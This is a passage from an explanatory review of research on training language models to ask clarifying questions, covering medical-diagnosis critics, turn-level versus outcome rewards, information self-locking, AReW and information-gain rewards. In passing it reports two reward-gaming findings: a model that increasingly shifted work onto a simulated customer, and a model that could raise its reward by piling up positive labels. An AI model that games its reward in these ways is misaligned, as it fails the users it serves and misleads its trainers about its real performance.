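The fixed model made the right diagnosis in 87% of cases when it received the complete patient record, and slightly more often with ALFA's questions. The difference is about four cases and could easily be chance, though Li and colleagues see it as a sign of emergent reasoning.

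Dividing quality into six attributes helped the 3B model more than the 8B one. When Li and colleagues left out one attribute at a time, accuracy fell by about 3 to 6 points, and it fell most without the attribute that discourages biased questions. Training on only the three medical attributes gave 86% accuracy, compared with 82% for only the three general ones, so a question's purpose mattered more than its wording, although the wording helped too.

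For example, one of the models trained only on the general attributes asked a clear, focused question that named "mono" (glandular fever), which could bias the diagnosis. A critic who looked only at the wording might have approved the question.

### Questions that judges prefer

Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare each trained model's questions with the untrained model's. Here are the results for the 3B model. PPO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that, unlike DPO, uses a reward model.

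| Training | GPT-4o preferred the trained model's question | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, averaged question-writers | 65% | 88% |
| DPO, pooled pairs | 69% | 85% |
| PPO, averaged question-writers | 65% | 87% |
| PPO, pooled pairs | 97% | 85% |
| PPO, averaged reward models | 98% | 84% |

The judge almost always preferred the questions of the last two models, yet these models led to slightly fewer correct diagnoses. Medical experts also ranked the last model's questions highest, with an 86% win rate, so the preference wasn't unique to GPT-4o.

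Li and colleagues attribute part of this to the simulation. The patient records contain only what people on the forum originally asked about, so a better question may get no useful answer. This is a fair point, and the accuracy differences are small enough that the preferred questions may not have been worse. But a critic who chose a model by these win rates would have expected a large improvement in diagnosis that didn't happen.

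A question can appeal to a judge without being the most useful one. In one example, someone wrote that their 24-year-old husband woke up drenched in sweat and that he took Zoloft and Vyvanse, both of which can cause sweating. The question that most experts ranked highest asked whether he felt intense heat or mild warmth, and whether he sweated all over or only in certain places. That question sounds attentive, but asking whether the sweating had got worse since he started the medicines would probably have done more to identify the cause.

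### Comments from a critic who knows the diagnosis

A critic can also write comments instead of comparing questions. Tu, Palepu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, used such a critic to train AMIE, Google's experimental system for medical consultations. AMIE itself played the doctor, the patient, a moderator who decided when the conversation was over, and the critic. The critic knew the patient's true diagnosis and assessed the doctor's messages by four criteria:

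- The doctor responds to the patient with empathy and professionalism, and keeps it brief.
- The doctor asks at most one or two questions per message and doesn't repeat any.
- The messages are natural and factually accurate, and don't reveal that the doctor is an AI.
- The doctor asks enough to identify at least two likely diagnoses, then asks targeted questions towards the true one and offers the right treatment.

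The doctor then started again with the same patient, this time able to see its previous attempt and the critic's comments. After two such revisions, the new dialogue was added to the training data. Each iteration produced 11,686 dialogues. AMIE learned to reproduce about three of the doctor's messages from each, but it never trained on the critic's comments.

This makes AMIE's critic a mixed case. Its criteria apply to individual messages, but it had access to the diagnosis, and the doctor revised whole consultations. The doctor also had access to the patient's earlier answers, which adds to the risk of teaching the model to ask questions that rely on hindsight.

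The study provides little evidence about whether the critic improved AMIE's questions. Tu and colleagues compared 1,142 dialogues before and after revision, and the revised versions scored higher on average on all four measures. But AMIE did the scoring, and the measures covered things like the patient's welfare rather than whether the doctor chose the right questions.

In text consultations based on 149 scenarios, with actors as patients, the finished AMIE system diagnosed more accurately than 20 primary care physicians. To find out why, Tu and colleagues had AMIE make diagnoses from the physicians' conversations as well as its own. It did about equally well with both, which suggests that its questions were about as good as the physicians' and that it was more accurate because it interpreted the answers better.

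AMIE matched physicians at gathering information, which is still impressive given how much other models fail to ask. But it was also trained on about 89,000 transcripts of real consultations, and it drafted and revised each message before sending it, so the critic's comments may have contributed a lot or very little to this result.

A later study of AMIE doesn't settle this either. In *Towards Democratization of Subspeciality Medical Expertise*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2024) had AMIE criticise and revise its own assessments of 204 heart patients, but it worked from written test results and didn't interview anyone.

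### A hidden list of missing facts

The critic can judge a question more easily if it is given the exact details the user left out. *When and What to Ask* uses a language model to remove details from complete exam questions and record them in a list. For example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain becomes one about "a patient" with chest pain. The list includes his age, his medical history, the sudden onset of the pain and details of his heart trace.

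During training, a judge with access to the list checks which items the model's latest question asks about. It can do this before the simulated user replies. The reward for each turn except the last is:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Gives an answer | −2.0 |
| Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the items | 0.8 |
| Asks about every item | 1.0 |

On the last turn, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs 1, and asking yet another question costs 2.

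This training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on incomplete questions from 33% to 62%. Before training, the model had obtained every item on the list in 21% of the conversations where it gave an answer, compared with 68% afterwards. Needless further questions remained rare, at 3%.

Some of the improvement in accuracy had nothing to do with asking, because the model also got better at the original, complete questions. Its average accuracy on those rose from 56% to 74% across the same four benchmarks. The gap in accuracy between complete and incomplete questions is a better measure of how well it asked. That gap still shrank considerably, from roughly 23 points to 13.

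On a separate benchmark, the training raised the share of vague requests the model asked about from 65% to 94%, but lowered the share of clear requests it answered directly from 100% to 63%. There were probably very few clear requests, since their reported shares are all multiples of one eighth. Still, the drop isn't surprising, because every training request had something missing and the model had no practice in recognising a complete one. As written, the reward rule also penalises any answer before the last turn, even if the user has already supplied everything on the list.

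The list contains whatever the language model removed, and a question about a decisive fact scores no higher than one about a minor detail. Long examination checklists have the same weakness. A question that covers one of the six items also scores 0.8, almost as much as one that covers all six.

### Feedback on turns and on whole conversations

In *Note2Chat*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) took their list of facts from hospital discharge notes, where doctors had recorded each patient's symptoms and history. They trained two versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model, one on preferences between whole consultations and the other on preferences between single messages.

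The score for a whole consultation combined the share of recorded findings that the model had uncovered with the accuracy of its diagnosis, minus a penalty for length. The critic for single messages gave a question 1 if the reply contained a new finding from the note and 0 if it didn't, so the question's score depended on the reply but not on anything after it. A diagnosis scored higher if the model had uncovered more findings and had ranked the right disease higher.

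| Model | Right diagnosis ranked first | Recorded findings uncovered | Average number of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole consultations, before preference training | 63% | 39% | 15.8 |
| Whole consultations, after | 62% | 55% | 27.5 |
| Single messages, before preference training | 61% | 45% | 20.5 |
| Single messages, after | 70% | 46% | 17.3 |

Training on preferences between whole consultations made the model ask far more questions, despite the penalty for length. It uncovered more findings, but its diagnoses were no better. When the model was trained on preferences between single messages instead, consultations became shorter and diagnoses more accurate. One likely reason is that the turn-level score compares asking with diagnosing at the same point in the conversation. A question that uncovers nothing new scores lower than a good diagnosis, so the model can learn to stop asking when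 its questions are no longer productive.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of turn-level feedback, because the model trained on single messages also wrote a hidden summary and plan before each message. It already did this before preference training, when it was no more accurate than the other model, so the summary and plan alone can't explain the improvement. They may, however, have helped the model benefit from turn-level feedback.

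*Prompt Reinforcing for Long-term Planning of Large Language Models* (Lin, Lubis and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison with written feedback. Its method rewrites a model's instructions without changing the model. In one version, a critic comments on each complete conversation. In the other, the critic predicts at each turn how the user will feel about the latest message and whether the conversation will succeed, and suggests improvements. It then summarises these comments, and another language model uses the summary to revise the instructions.

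Lin and colleagues tested this on writing database queries for users who revealed their requirements gradually, and on helping users find and book things such as hotels and trains. The table shows average success rates:

| Feedback | Database queries | Bookings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 42.0% |
| On the whole conversation | 38.8% | 56.5% |
| On each turn | 40.8% | 57.5% |
| On each turn, with earlier instructions and feedback also available | 47.7% | 61.9% |

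Feedback on each turn made progress faster and steadier at first, but feedback on whole conversations eventually led to similar results on bookings. The larger gain in the last row came from remembering earlier revisions. Lin and colleagues didn't report results for adding this memory to whole-conversation feedback, so the gain isn't evidence for judging single turns.

Turn-level feedback probably had less effect here than in Note2Chat because the critic merged its comments into general advice. Such advice can tell a model to clarify ambiguous requests, but it can't easily specify the best question in each situation. The success rates also don't show whether the model's questions improved.

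### Where the critic gets its foresight

The two-clue case is a harder test for all of these critics. In it, findings X and Y identify the disease only when combined, but question C looks more useful at first.

ALFA's attributes don't favour question X over question C. Both can be clear, focused and easy to answer, so the choice depends on diagnostic relevance. A critic who considers one question at a time would choose C.

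Knowing the diagnosis, as AMIE's critic did, doesn't help either. X is equally common in both diseases, so a critic who knows the patient has A still has no reason to think that asking about X leads towards that diagnosis.

A critic with a list would reward the question about X if X was on it. The foresight comes from whoever made the list. A doctor who wrote down both findings presumably knew they mattered, and the critic only has to match the question to the note. The critic would reward C just as much if C was on the list too.

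A critic therefore has to know that X and Y matter together before it can prefer X. This is realistic when the combination is common knowledge in the field. For example, many diagnostic criteria require particular combinations of symptoms. A language model that has learned these from textbooks could recognise the value of the first question before anyone has asked the second.

It is much less realistic when the combination is specific to one user. Suppose someone asks for a program whose right design depends on how two settings in their company's software interact. A critic who has never seen that software can't know that the model should ask about both.

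The critic also needs more knowledge than the model it teaches. In ALFA, a model with 405 billion parameters wrote the examples for models with 3 and 8 billion, so the examples could include medical knowledge the smaller models lacked. In AMIE, the same model served as both critic and doctor, and the critic's only additional medical knowledge was the diagnosis.

Even a knowledgeable critic has to assume something about what the model will do next. Asking about X is worthwhile only if the model then asks about Y and interprets the two answers together. A critic trained to predict outcomes could learn from the model's past conversations how often it does this, but one that relies on textbook knowledge has to guess.

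## Why the final result alone can teach a model to stop asking

A critic who judges a question by its wording has to guess what the model will do with the reply, whereas the final result reflects everything the model did next. In the two-clue case, a doctor who asks about X and then Y always reaches the right diagnosis, so an outcome reward credits both questions without anyone having to know beforehand that the two findings matter together.

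In practice, rewarding only the outcome, the obvious alternative to turn-level critique, can raise a model's accuracy without making it better at asking questions.

### Good questions in failed conversations

Plain GRPO gives every message in a conversation the same advantage. A right diagnosis therefore reinforces even a pointless question about the coughing patient's pets, and a wrong one penalizes even a good question about his medicines. Over many conversations, these errors partly cancel out. The question about pets also appears in failed consultations, so its average credit should end up close to zero, while a helpful question appears more often in successful ones. But how many conversations this takes depends on how well the model uses the replies.

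Suppose a model gets 40% of diagnoses right by guessing from the opening complaint, and would get all of them right if it asked about medicines and used the reply. If it uses the reply 90% of the time, asking raises its success rate to 94%. If it uses the reply only 10% of the time, asking raises it to just 46%. In the first case, the developer needs about four consultations with the question and four without it for the difference in success rates to reach twice its standard error. In the second, the developer needs about 540 of each.

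Longer tasks make this worse. Zhang cites a software-engineering set-up where models averaged about 64 turns per task, and points out that one wrong step on turn 3 receives the same penalty as the dozens of correct steps after it.

### Two weaknesses that hide each other

The same example shows why a model can get stuck. The table gives its success rate for different combinations of asking about medicines and using the reply:

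| | Uses 10% of replies | Uses every reply |
|---|---|---|
| Asks in 10% of consultations | 40.6% | 46% |
| Asks in every consultation | 46% | 100% |

A model in the top left corner gains little from asking better questions, because it still ignores the replies, or from using replies better, because it still rarely gets a useful one.

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* that this happens in real training. They divide the model's task into action selection (here, choosing what to ask) and belief tracking. When training gets stuck because both abilities are weak, they call it information self-locking.

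They studied it mainly in two tasks. One was MediQ, where the model could ask up to eight questions and after every reply scored each of the four possible answers from 0 to 1. In the other, the model had to work out how much a user cared about various qualities of films. For each question, it picked two films and a few qualities, and the user said which film they preferred on those qualities alone. The question is informative only if each film is ahead on at least one of the chosen qualities, because if one film is ahead on all of them, the answer is predictable.

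Qwen2.5-7B was trained with PPO and received a reward only at the end. Its rewards rose in both tasks, but its questions became no more informative, and sometimes less. Belief tracking improved only slightly. In a version of the film task with three qualities per question, the trained model's questions scored 0.05 out of 1 for informativeness.

Zou and colleagues tested whether poor belief tracking was hiding the value of good questions. They kept the questions and replies the same but changed what updated the belief. Informative questions correlated much more closely with success when a fixed rule or a stronger model updated the belief than when the trained model did. This is good evidence that the questions had value that the model's own results did not reflect.

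### When every reply is "Unknown"

Zou and colleagues also tested how much the model depended on its patients' replies. They replaced every reply in MediQ with "Unknown" and measured accuracy again:

| | Real replies | Every reply "Unknown" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.25% | 30.50% | 10.75 points |
| After training | 61.00% | 55.50% | 5.50 points |

Training raised the model's accuracy by about 20 points with real replies and by 25 points without any replies. The whole improvement could therefore have come from better answers based on the opening information. The model also became more resistant to changing its beliefs, with a measure of how consistently it kept to them rising from 78.7 to 92.8.

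The difference may have been smaller after training partly because the model had become better at guessing, which left fewer errors for replies to correct. Real replies corrected about 15% of the errors that the model made without information before training, and about 12% afterwards. The test is therefore stronger evidence that training failed to improve the model's use of replies than that training made it worse.

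The trained model scores 61.00% in this test, but plain PPO scores 50.50% on MediQ in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. It's hard to be sure how large the effect is without knowing which training run the test used.

### How slowly a locked model can improve

Zou and colleagues support these results with a theorem. It describes each ability by a number based on the probability that the belief gives to the right answer:

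- I is how much the model's questions would raise this probability, on average, if an ideal reasoner read the replies.
- C is the average total of all the increases in this probability during the model's own conversations. Decreases don't count.

A model is locked when both numbers are below chosen thresholds. The theorem limits how much one training update can raise them:

increase in I ≤ η × α × C

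increase in C ≤ η × (β₁ × I + β₂ × C)

Here η is the size of the update, and α, β₁ and β₂ are constants that depend on the task. Both limits also include a remainder that is negligible for small updates. If the model hardly uses replies, C is small, so its questions can improve only slowly. Belief tracking can improve a little on its own through the β₂ term, which fits the slight gains in the experiments.

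A locked model therefore needs a minimum number of updates to escape. For example, if the larger of the two numbers can grow by at most 1% per update and starts at a tenth of the threshold, escaping takes at least about 230 updates. The PPO experiments ran for 200 updates. The 1% is only an illustration, because the constants for real models are unknown.

The proof assumes that the same question always gets the same reply from the same patient, and that the effects of training are smooth and bounded. It also rests on these assumptions:

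- The expected reward depends only on the final probability of the right answer, and rises smoothly with it or stays level.
- The harm from bad belief updates doesn't depend on which question the model asked.
- The expected progress in any one turn is at most a fixed multiple of C.
- The information still available at any point in the conversation is at most a fixed multiple of I.
- A small difference in belief now leads to at most a proportionate difference later.

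The assumption about progress in a single turn comes close to assuming the conclusion. It rules out a model that is generally bad at using replies but understands an unusually clear one, such as "My pharmacist says this tablet often causes a cough."

The assumption about available information fits the two-clue case badly. If a model rarely asks about X but always asks about Y afterwards, I is small because few conversations get as far as X, yet much information is available in those that do. The assumption can still hold if the multiple is large enough, but the theorem then allows much faster improvement.

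The proof also treats learning to ask and learning to update beliefs as separate updates, but in practice both change the same network. Most importantly, the theorem only limits improvement. It gives no reason to expect questions to get worse, so the evidence that they sometimes do comes entirely from the experiments.

### Moving credit within a conversation

The proposed cure, AReW (short for advantage reweighting), keeps the outcome reward and adds a simple form of turn-level critique. Each step receives a label of +1, 0 or −1. In MediQ, a question gets +1 if the patient gives an informative reply and −1 if the patient can't answer or the question repeats an earlier one. If a conversation has P positive and N negative labels, each step t gets a coefficient:

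- u_t = 1/P if the label is +1
- u_t = −1/N if the label is −1
- u_t = 0 if the label is 0

Training then replaces the advantage A_t with A_t + λu_t, where λ sets the strength of the correction. The coefficients add up to zero, so the correction only moves credit from steps with negative labels to steps with positive ones.

Suppose the model asks the coughing patient four questions, and three of them bring out something new. Every question starts with an advantage of −1 if the diagnosis is wrong and +1 if it is right. With λ = 0.6, the advantages become:

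| Question | Label | u_t | Wrong diagnosis | Right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you take any regular medicines? | +1 | 1/3 | −0.8 | 1.2 |
| What is the tablet called? | +1 | 1/3 | −0.8 | 1.2 |
| Have you had a fever? | +1 | 1/3 | −0.8 | 1.2 |
| Do you take any regular medicines? (again) | −1 | −1 | −1.6 | 0.4 |

The repeated question now gets a lower advantage than the others, whether the diagnosis is right or wrong. The good questions in the failed consultation still become less likely, but by less than before. A larger λ would give them a positive advantage, but Zou and colleagues found that when the correction was too strong, the model improved quickly at first, then training became unstable and performance eventually collapsed.

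The correction also needs both positive and negative labels in the same conversation. If a model asked only useless questions, there would be no good ones to shift credit to, and the model would learn nothing from labels for questions alone. AReW can therefore help only a model that already asks good questions occasionally.

Belief updates can get labels too. In the film task, an update after an informative question gets +1 if it moves the model's estimate closer to the user's true preferences. In a third task, FloDial, the model diagnoses faulty devices, and an update after a yes-or-no answer gets +1 if it raises the model's confidence in the true fault.

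### Results with and without labels

The table compares success rates on some of the tasks. FloDial has an easy and a hard version, and the film task here is the one with three qualities per question.

| Task and model | No training | Outcome reward only | Plus question labels | Plus question and belief labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MediQ, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.00% | 50.50% | 57.25% | 61.25% |
| MediQ, Llama-3.1-8B | 35.25% | 63.50% | 71.75% | 70.75% |
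| FloDial (hard), Qwen2.5-7B | 13.33% | 21.33% | 36.00% | 42.33% |
| Films, Qwen2.5-7B | 10.00% | 18.33% | 32.00% | 80.33% |

Across seven tasks and two models, both kinds of AReW always beat the outcome reward alone, although one gain was only 0.4 points. Adding belief labels to question labels helped in 11 of 14 comparisons. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 74.67% on MediQ without any of this training.

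Self-locking also appeared with GRPO and a related algorithm, GSPO, so comparing several conversations about the same case didn't prevent it. But the GRPO runs compared only three conversations at a time, and larger groups might do better.

A final score can also reward the wrong habit, as in a customer-service test where the model could fix a telephone problem with its own tools or talk a simulated customer through the repair. When trained with the outcome reward alone, the model increasingly left the work to the customer, which solved some tasks but not those that required the model's own tools. With AReW, the average reward rose from 0.20 to 0.50 over 70 updates, and the model used its own tools much more.

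### New information that may not matter

MediQ labels each question by whether the patient reveals something new, even if the information doesn't help. If the patient's record mentions a dog, asking about pets gets the same +1 as asking about medicines. A sensible question about something missing from the record gets −1. In FloDial, a "yes" answer gets +1 and a "no" gets 0, even though a "no" can be just as informative.

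Such crude labels have one advantage over information gain. In the two-clue case, asking about X earns +1 because the patient's answer is new, even though it doesn't yet change the odds between the diseases. But question C also earns +1, so the labels don't teach the model to prefer X.

Zou and colleagues also had GPT-5 rate the MediQ consultations with a rubric, which gives a second measure of whether the questions improved. On the measure used in the main experiments, the score for informative questions rose from 0.222 with the outcome reward alone to 0.539 with both kinds of labels, but GPT-5's rating of the questions rose only from 0.275 to 0.335. Its rating of belief tracking rose much more, from 0.355 to 0.666. On MediQ, AReW may therefore have improved the model's use of replies more than its questions. In the film task, GPT-5's rating of the questions rose from 0.177 to 0.669, so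 the improvement there looks real by either measure.

Most of the belief labels depend on the right answer. They need no extra data, because the outcome reward depends on it too, but they can penalise sound reasoning. For example, the drug is the cause in 20 of the 30 coughing men who turn out to be on an ACE inhibitor, so the doctor should raise its probability to 67%. For the other ten, this correct update lowers the doctor's confidence in the true cause, and a label based on that confidence would be −1.

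MediQ uses a different rule after an informative reply. The update gets +1 if the belief moves at least as far as it would have if the patient had said "unknown". This rule doesn't use the right answer, so it rewards a large change even when the model moves towards the wrong diagnosis.

### How accurate the labels have to be

Labels this crude will often be wrong. Zou and colleagues therefore derive a condition for when they still help. If a is the labels' accuracy, with more weight on steps that matter more, the extra gain in informativeness from one update is

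η × W × (2a − 1)

where W is the total weight. With perfect labels the factor in brackets is 1, with 80% accuracy it is 0.6, and with 50% accuracy it is 0. Labels should thus help whenever they are better than a coin toss.

To test how AReW copes with errors, Zou and colleagues flipped some of the labels at random:

| Share of labels flipped | Films | FloDial (hard) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3% | 36.0% |
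| 10% | 40.0% | 30.3% |
| 20% | 65.0% | 29.0% |
| 30% | 31.3% | 27.6% |
| 40% | 22.3% | 30.6% |
| 50% | 30.3% | 23.3% |
| Outcome reward only | 18.3% | 21.3% |

Performance mostly falls as errors increase, but the results fit the formula only loosely. In the film task, flipping 10% of the labels did more damage than flipping 20%. When half of the labels are flipped at random, they contain no information, yet the model still scored 12 points higher than with the outcome reward alone. Differences between training runs probably explain these results, but each setting has only one figure, so the size of those differences is unknown. The formula also describes the effect of one small update on the model's questions, so it can't predict final scores exactly.

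The kind of labeling error also matters. In another test, the model received real labels only for the last 40% of turns. Filling in the rest with +1 did more harm than filling them in with −1, so labeling a bad question as good seems worse than labeling a good one as bad.

A developer could also add the labels directly to the reward. On the film task, this worked almost as well as AReW when the labels were accurate (73.67% compared with 80.33%), but much worse when 20% of them were flipped (32.33% compared with 65.00%). With direct rewards, each positive label adds to the total, so a model can increase its reward by collecting more of them. Under AReW, extra positive labels share the same total credit.

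Another experiment changed 30% of the negative labels to positive. With direct rewards, the model ended up with almost six times as much positively labelled text as negatively labelled text and succeeded in 23.33% of conversations. With AReW, it ended up with 1.58 times as much and succeeded in 30.67%.

### Final scores that did increase questioning

A reward at the end of a conversation doesn't always discourage a model from gathering information. *TrustMed-RL* trained an 8-billion-parameter model to investigate rare diseases by interviewing patients, examining them, ordering tests and consulting specialists. One version used GRPO with a single score per consultation, apart from a tiny penalty for invalid actions. Another also compared decisions made at similar stages of different consultations. Both started from a model that had learned to imitate example consultations:

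| Training | Correct diagnoses | Test findings obtained | Actions that revealed something new | Turns spent on examinations and tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 24.7% | 57.1% | 7.7 | 10.2 |
| Plus one score per consultation | 34.5% | 73.9% | 9.1 | 18.3 |
| Plus comparisons of similar stages | 37.1% | 73.2% | 8.5 | 17.8 |

The single score was enough to make the model gather much more evidence, but it measured more than the diagnosis. If a case included images, the reward was

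d × (0.10 + 0.90 × √c)

where d is the credit for the diagnosis and c is the share of the image-based records for which the model had obtained a specialist's report. A correct diagnosis earned 0.10 with no reports, 0.55 with a quarter of them and 1.00 with all of them. *TrustMed-RL* didn't test the reward without this term, so the diagnosis alone may not have had the same effect. Note2Chat's whole-consultation score, which likewise counted the findings that the model had uncovered, also led to many more questions.

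Some of the extra investigation was probably wasted. After training on the single score, the model spent about 80% more turns on examinations and tests than after imitation training, but the number of actions that revealed something new rose by only 18%.

The model's starting point may also have helped. The theorem applies only to models that are bad at both asking questions and using the replies, and this model had already learned to carry out a consultation by imitating examples. If so, that is a reason to train a model on good examples before rewarding its results, but the study didn't test this explanation.

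*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to clarify ambiguous booking requests, such as those for hotels and restaurants. The model's success rate rose from 25.63% to 46.17%, and the average conversation shrank from 8.1 turns to 5.8. Training rewarded the model for using the required format and for asking questions that a language-model judge rated highly, but not for completing the booking.

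Acikgoz and colleagues also trained the model with DPO on pairs of whole conversations, which worked about equally well (45.73%). Each pair had the same user goal. In the preferred conversation, the assistant asked for clarification and succeeded, while in the rejected one it didn't ask and failed. Feedback on whole conversations can therefore teach a model to ask if the conversations differ mainly in whether it asked. Another language model wrote these pairs to differ in that way. When a model produces its own conversations, they usually differ in many other ways, and you can't tell from the results alone which difference mattered.

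## Rewarding a question for the information it brings

AReW's labels for a medical consultation record only whether the patient revealed something new, even if it was unimportant. A more precise score measures how much the reply changed the belief about the answer. Several recent training methods compute this score automatically after each reply, but they differ in whose belief they measure and how they turn the change into credit.

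### Counting what a reply rules out

Belief is easiest to measure when every possible answer can be listed. Nath and colleagues built a game with this property to test their method, ECHO. A model has ten turns to find a secret whole number, which lies between 1 and 100 during training. Each turn, it asks a question of one of five clue holders, all played by GPT-4o-mini. Each clue holder knows only about certain properties of the number, such as divisibility or range. A program then crosses off the numbers that the reply rules out and treats the rest as equally likely.

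The main reward for a question is the share of the remaining numbers that the reply eliminates:

(numbers before − numbers after) / numbers before

If the numbers from 1 to 10 remain and the model learns that the secret is even, the reward is 0.5. A lucky guess can earn more in a single game, but a yes-or-no question that applies to a share p of the remaining numbers earns 2p(1 − p) on average, which is highest when the question splits them in half. Smaller rewards and penalties encourage the model to choose the right clue holder, avoid repetition and finish quickly.

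ECHO then compares questions asked at the same turn in different games, as Auzina and colleagues do. Suppose the third questions in four games eliminate 50%, 50%, 10% and 10% of the numbers. The mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation 0.2, so these questions get advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the rest of each game has no effect on them. The comparison is approximate, because by the third turn one game may have 40 numbers left and another only three. An exact comparison would need many questions tried from the same point in the same game, which takes a lot of compute.

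| Model | Games solved | Questions that ruled out nothing | Games solved despite such a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untrained | 8% | 39% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 15% | 39% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ECHO | 45% | 19% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43% | 25% | 17% |

The GRPO version used the same rewards but summed them over the whole game and gave every question the same credit. The large gap between it and ECHO is therefore good evidence for crediting each turn separately, at least in this game.

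Two features of the game suit ECHO well. The prompt lists the numbers that remain, so the model doesn't have to track its own belief, and failing to do so was half of the self-locking problem that Zou and colleagues described. The secret number also determines the answer to every question, so the game meets the independence condition under which an asker can do well by always choosing the best single question.

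The other test was a building game called CRAFT. Three simulated directors each know one side of a structure, and the trained model has to build it from their descriptions, asking for clarification when necessary. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with ECHO completed more structures within 20 turns than Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 5. But the main reward in this test was for progress on the structure, so the result supports turn-level credit more than it supports rewarding information.

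### What ECHO's theorem proves

Nath and colleagues describe questioning as a decision problem about beliefs. Each reply changes the probabilities of a hidden fact's possible values. The best next question depends only on those probabilities, the visible state of the task and the number of turns left.

The first is the 2^(1−d) limit on how often an asker can succeed over d turns if it ignores what it has learned. The proof uses a hidden string of d zeros and ones. Choosing 0 on the first turn reveals the first digit. After that, the asker sees the next digit only by repeating the one it has just seen. An asker who uses the replies always succeeds, while one who knows only the turn number must guess on every turn after the first.

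A language model can read the replies, so this part doesn't show that an outcome reward would fail to teach it to use them. The example does suggest why learning this way might be slow. With ten digits, a model that starts by choosing at random succeeds about once in 1,000 games. Almost every GRPO group would contain only failures, and the model would learn nothing from those groups, whereas a reward for each revealed digit would help from the start.

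The second part concerns credit based only on a conversation's total score, G. Let A be the true advantage of a question, meaning how much better it was than the alternatives given what the asker believed at the time. The smallest possible mean squared error in estimating A from G is

E[Var(A | G)]

This is the variation in A among conversations with the same total, averaged over the totals. Suppose two equally common consultations both end in the right diagnosis, but the second question had a true advantage of 0.3 in one and −0.1 in the other. A rule based only on the totals has to give both questions the same credit. The best shared value is 0.1, which is off by 0.2 each time, for a mean squared error of 0.04.

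This limit applies to the accuracy of credit in a single conversation, and such errors partly cancel out over many conversations. The theorem also doesn't show that ECHO assigns credit correctly. A question's true advantage includes everything that follows from it, but ECHO mainly rewards what the question eliminates immediately.

### The right answer with and without the reply

Outside such games there is rarely a list of candidates to cross off. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, use a language model's probability of the right answer instead. Their method, CIGAsk, takes a frozen model, which training doesn't change, and has it read the conversation twice, once with the user's latest reply and once without. The information gain of the question is

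log P(right answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(right answer | conversation without it)

For example, a user asks about an operating loss in a table that covers 2018 and 2019. The model asks which year they mean, and they say 2019. If the reply raises the frozen model's probability of the right figure from 0.3 to 0.9, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A vaguer question, such as one asking for more context, might only get the user to repeat what they first asked, for a gain near zero.

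This reward says nothing about conversations in which the model never asks, so Li and colleagues add a bonus for the decision to ask. It requires a label stating whether the request was ambiguous:

| | Model asks at least once | Model never asks |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

Each question's information gain counts only toward the reward for that question, while the bonus and the score for the final answer apply to the whole conversation. GPT-4o played the user and was given the user's intended meaning. The main test had 1,952 questions about financial tables and text. F1, which runs from 0 to 1 here, measures how closely the final answer matches the right one.

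| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | F1 | F1 when the model asked | Asked if ambiguous | Asked if clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.581 | – | 0% | 0% |
| Plus outcome reward | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Plus outcome and information rewards | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Plus outcome reward and bonus | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Plus all three (CIGAsk) | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

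The bonus accounts for most of the increase in asking. The information reward raises F1 by about 0.05 with or without the bonus, and raises it slightly more for answers that follow a question. This fits the idea that the information reward teaches the model what to ask, although the F1 scores in the third column come from different sets of requests.

Each row is a single training run, and the results depend heavily on the settings. With a bonus of 0.1 or 0.5 instead of 0.3, F1 was 0.70, lower than with no bonus. An improvement of 0.05 could therefore be partly due to chance. The effect was larger in a 3-billion-parameter model. Without the information reward, it asked about as often, but its F1 after asking fell to almost zero.

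### Whose belief counts

Auzina and colleagues instead measure the belief of the model they are training. After every turn in Twenty Questions, they compute the probability the model assigns to the secret word and reward the increase in that probability's logarithm. They argue that a question's usefulness depends on what the asker already knows. A 4-billion-parameter model won 34% of games after this training, compared with 24% after GRPO with an outcome reward and 13% before either kind of training.

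*Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, or IGPO (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), applies the same idea to models that question a search engine. It rewards the increase in the probability itself rather than its logarithm, so going from 1% to 2% earns the same as going from 50% to 51%. With logarithms, the first increase would earn 35 times as much, so the model would also get substantial credit for early progress towards an answer that still looks unlikely.

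*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a reply changes what the model does next, rather than belief in the answer. If the coughing patient says he takes a blood-pressure tablet, the model is likely to ask for its name. It would be much less likely to ask this if he had revealed nothing. The reward for the question about medicines is the average difference in log-probability between these two cases, taken over the words of the next message.

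| Method | Whose probabilities | Probability of | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIGAsk | a frozen model | the right answer | the same conversation without the reply |
| Auzina and colleagues | the model in training | the right answer | the previous turn |
| IGPO | the model in training | the right answer | the previous turn |
| InfoPO | the model in training | its own next message | the same conversation with the reply replaced by "No information found" |

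A self-locked model's own belief is a poor measure of a question's value, because even a good question gets almost no reward. Auzina and colleagues first checked that their models' beliefs rose as information came in, and rose faster in successful games. They also let a model draft eight questions at each turn and ask the one whose reply would raise its belief most. This improved its success rate, so belief was a useful signal in their game.

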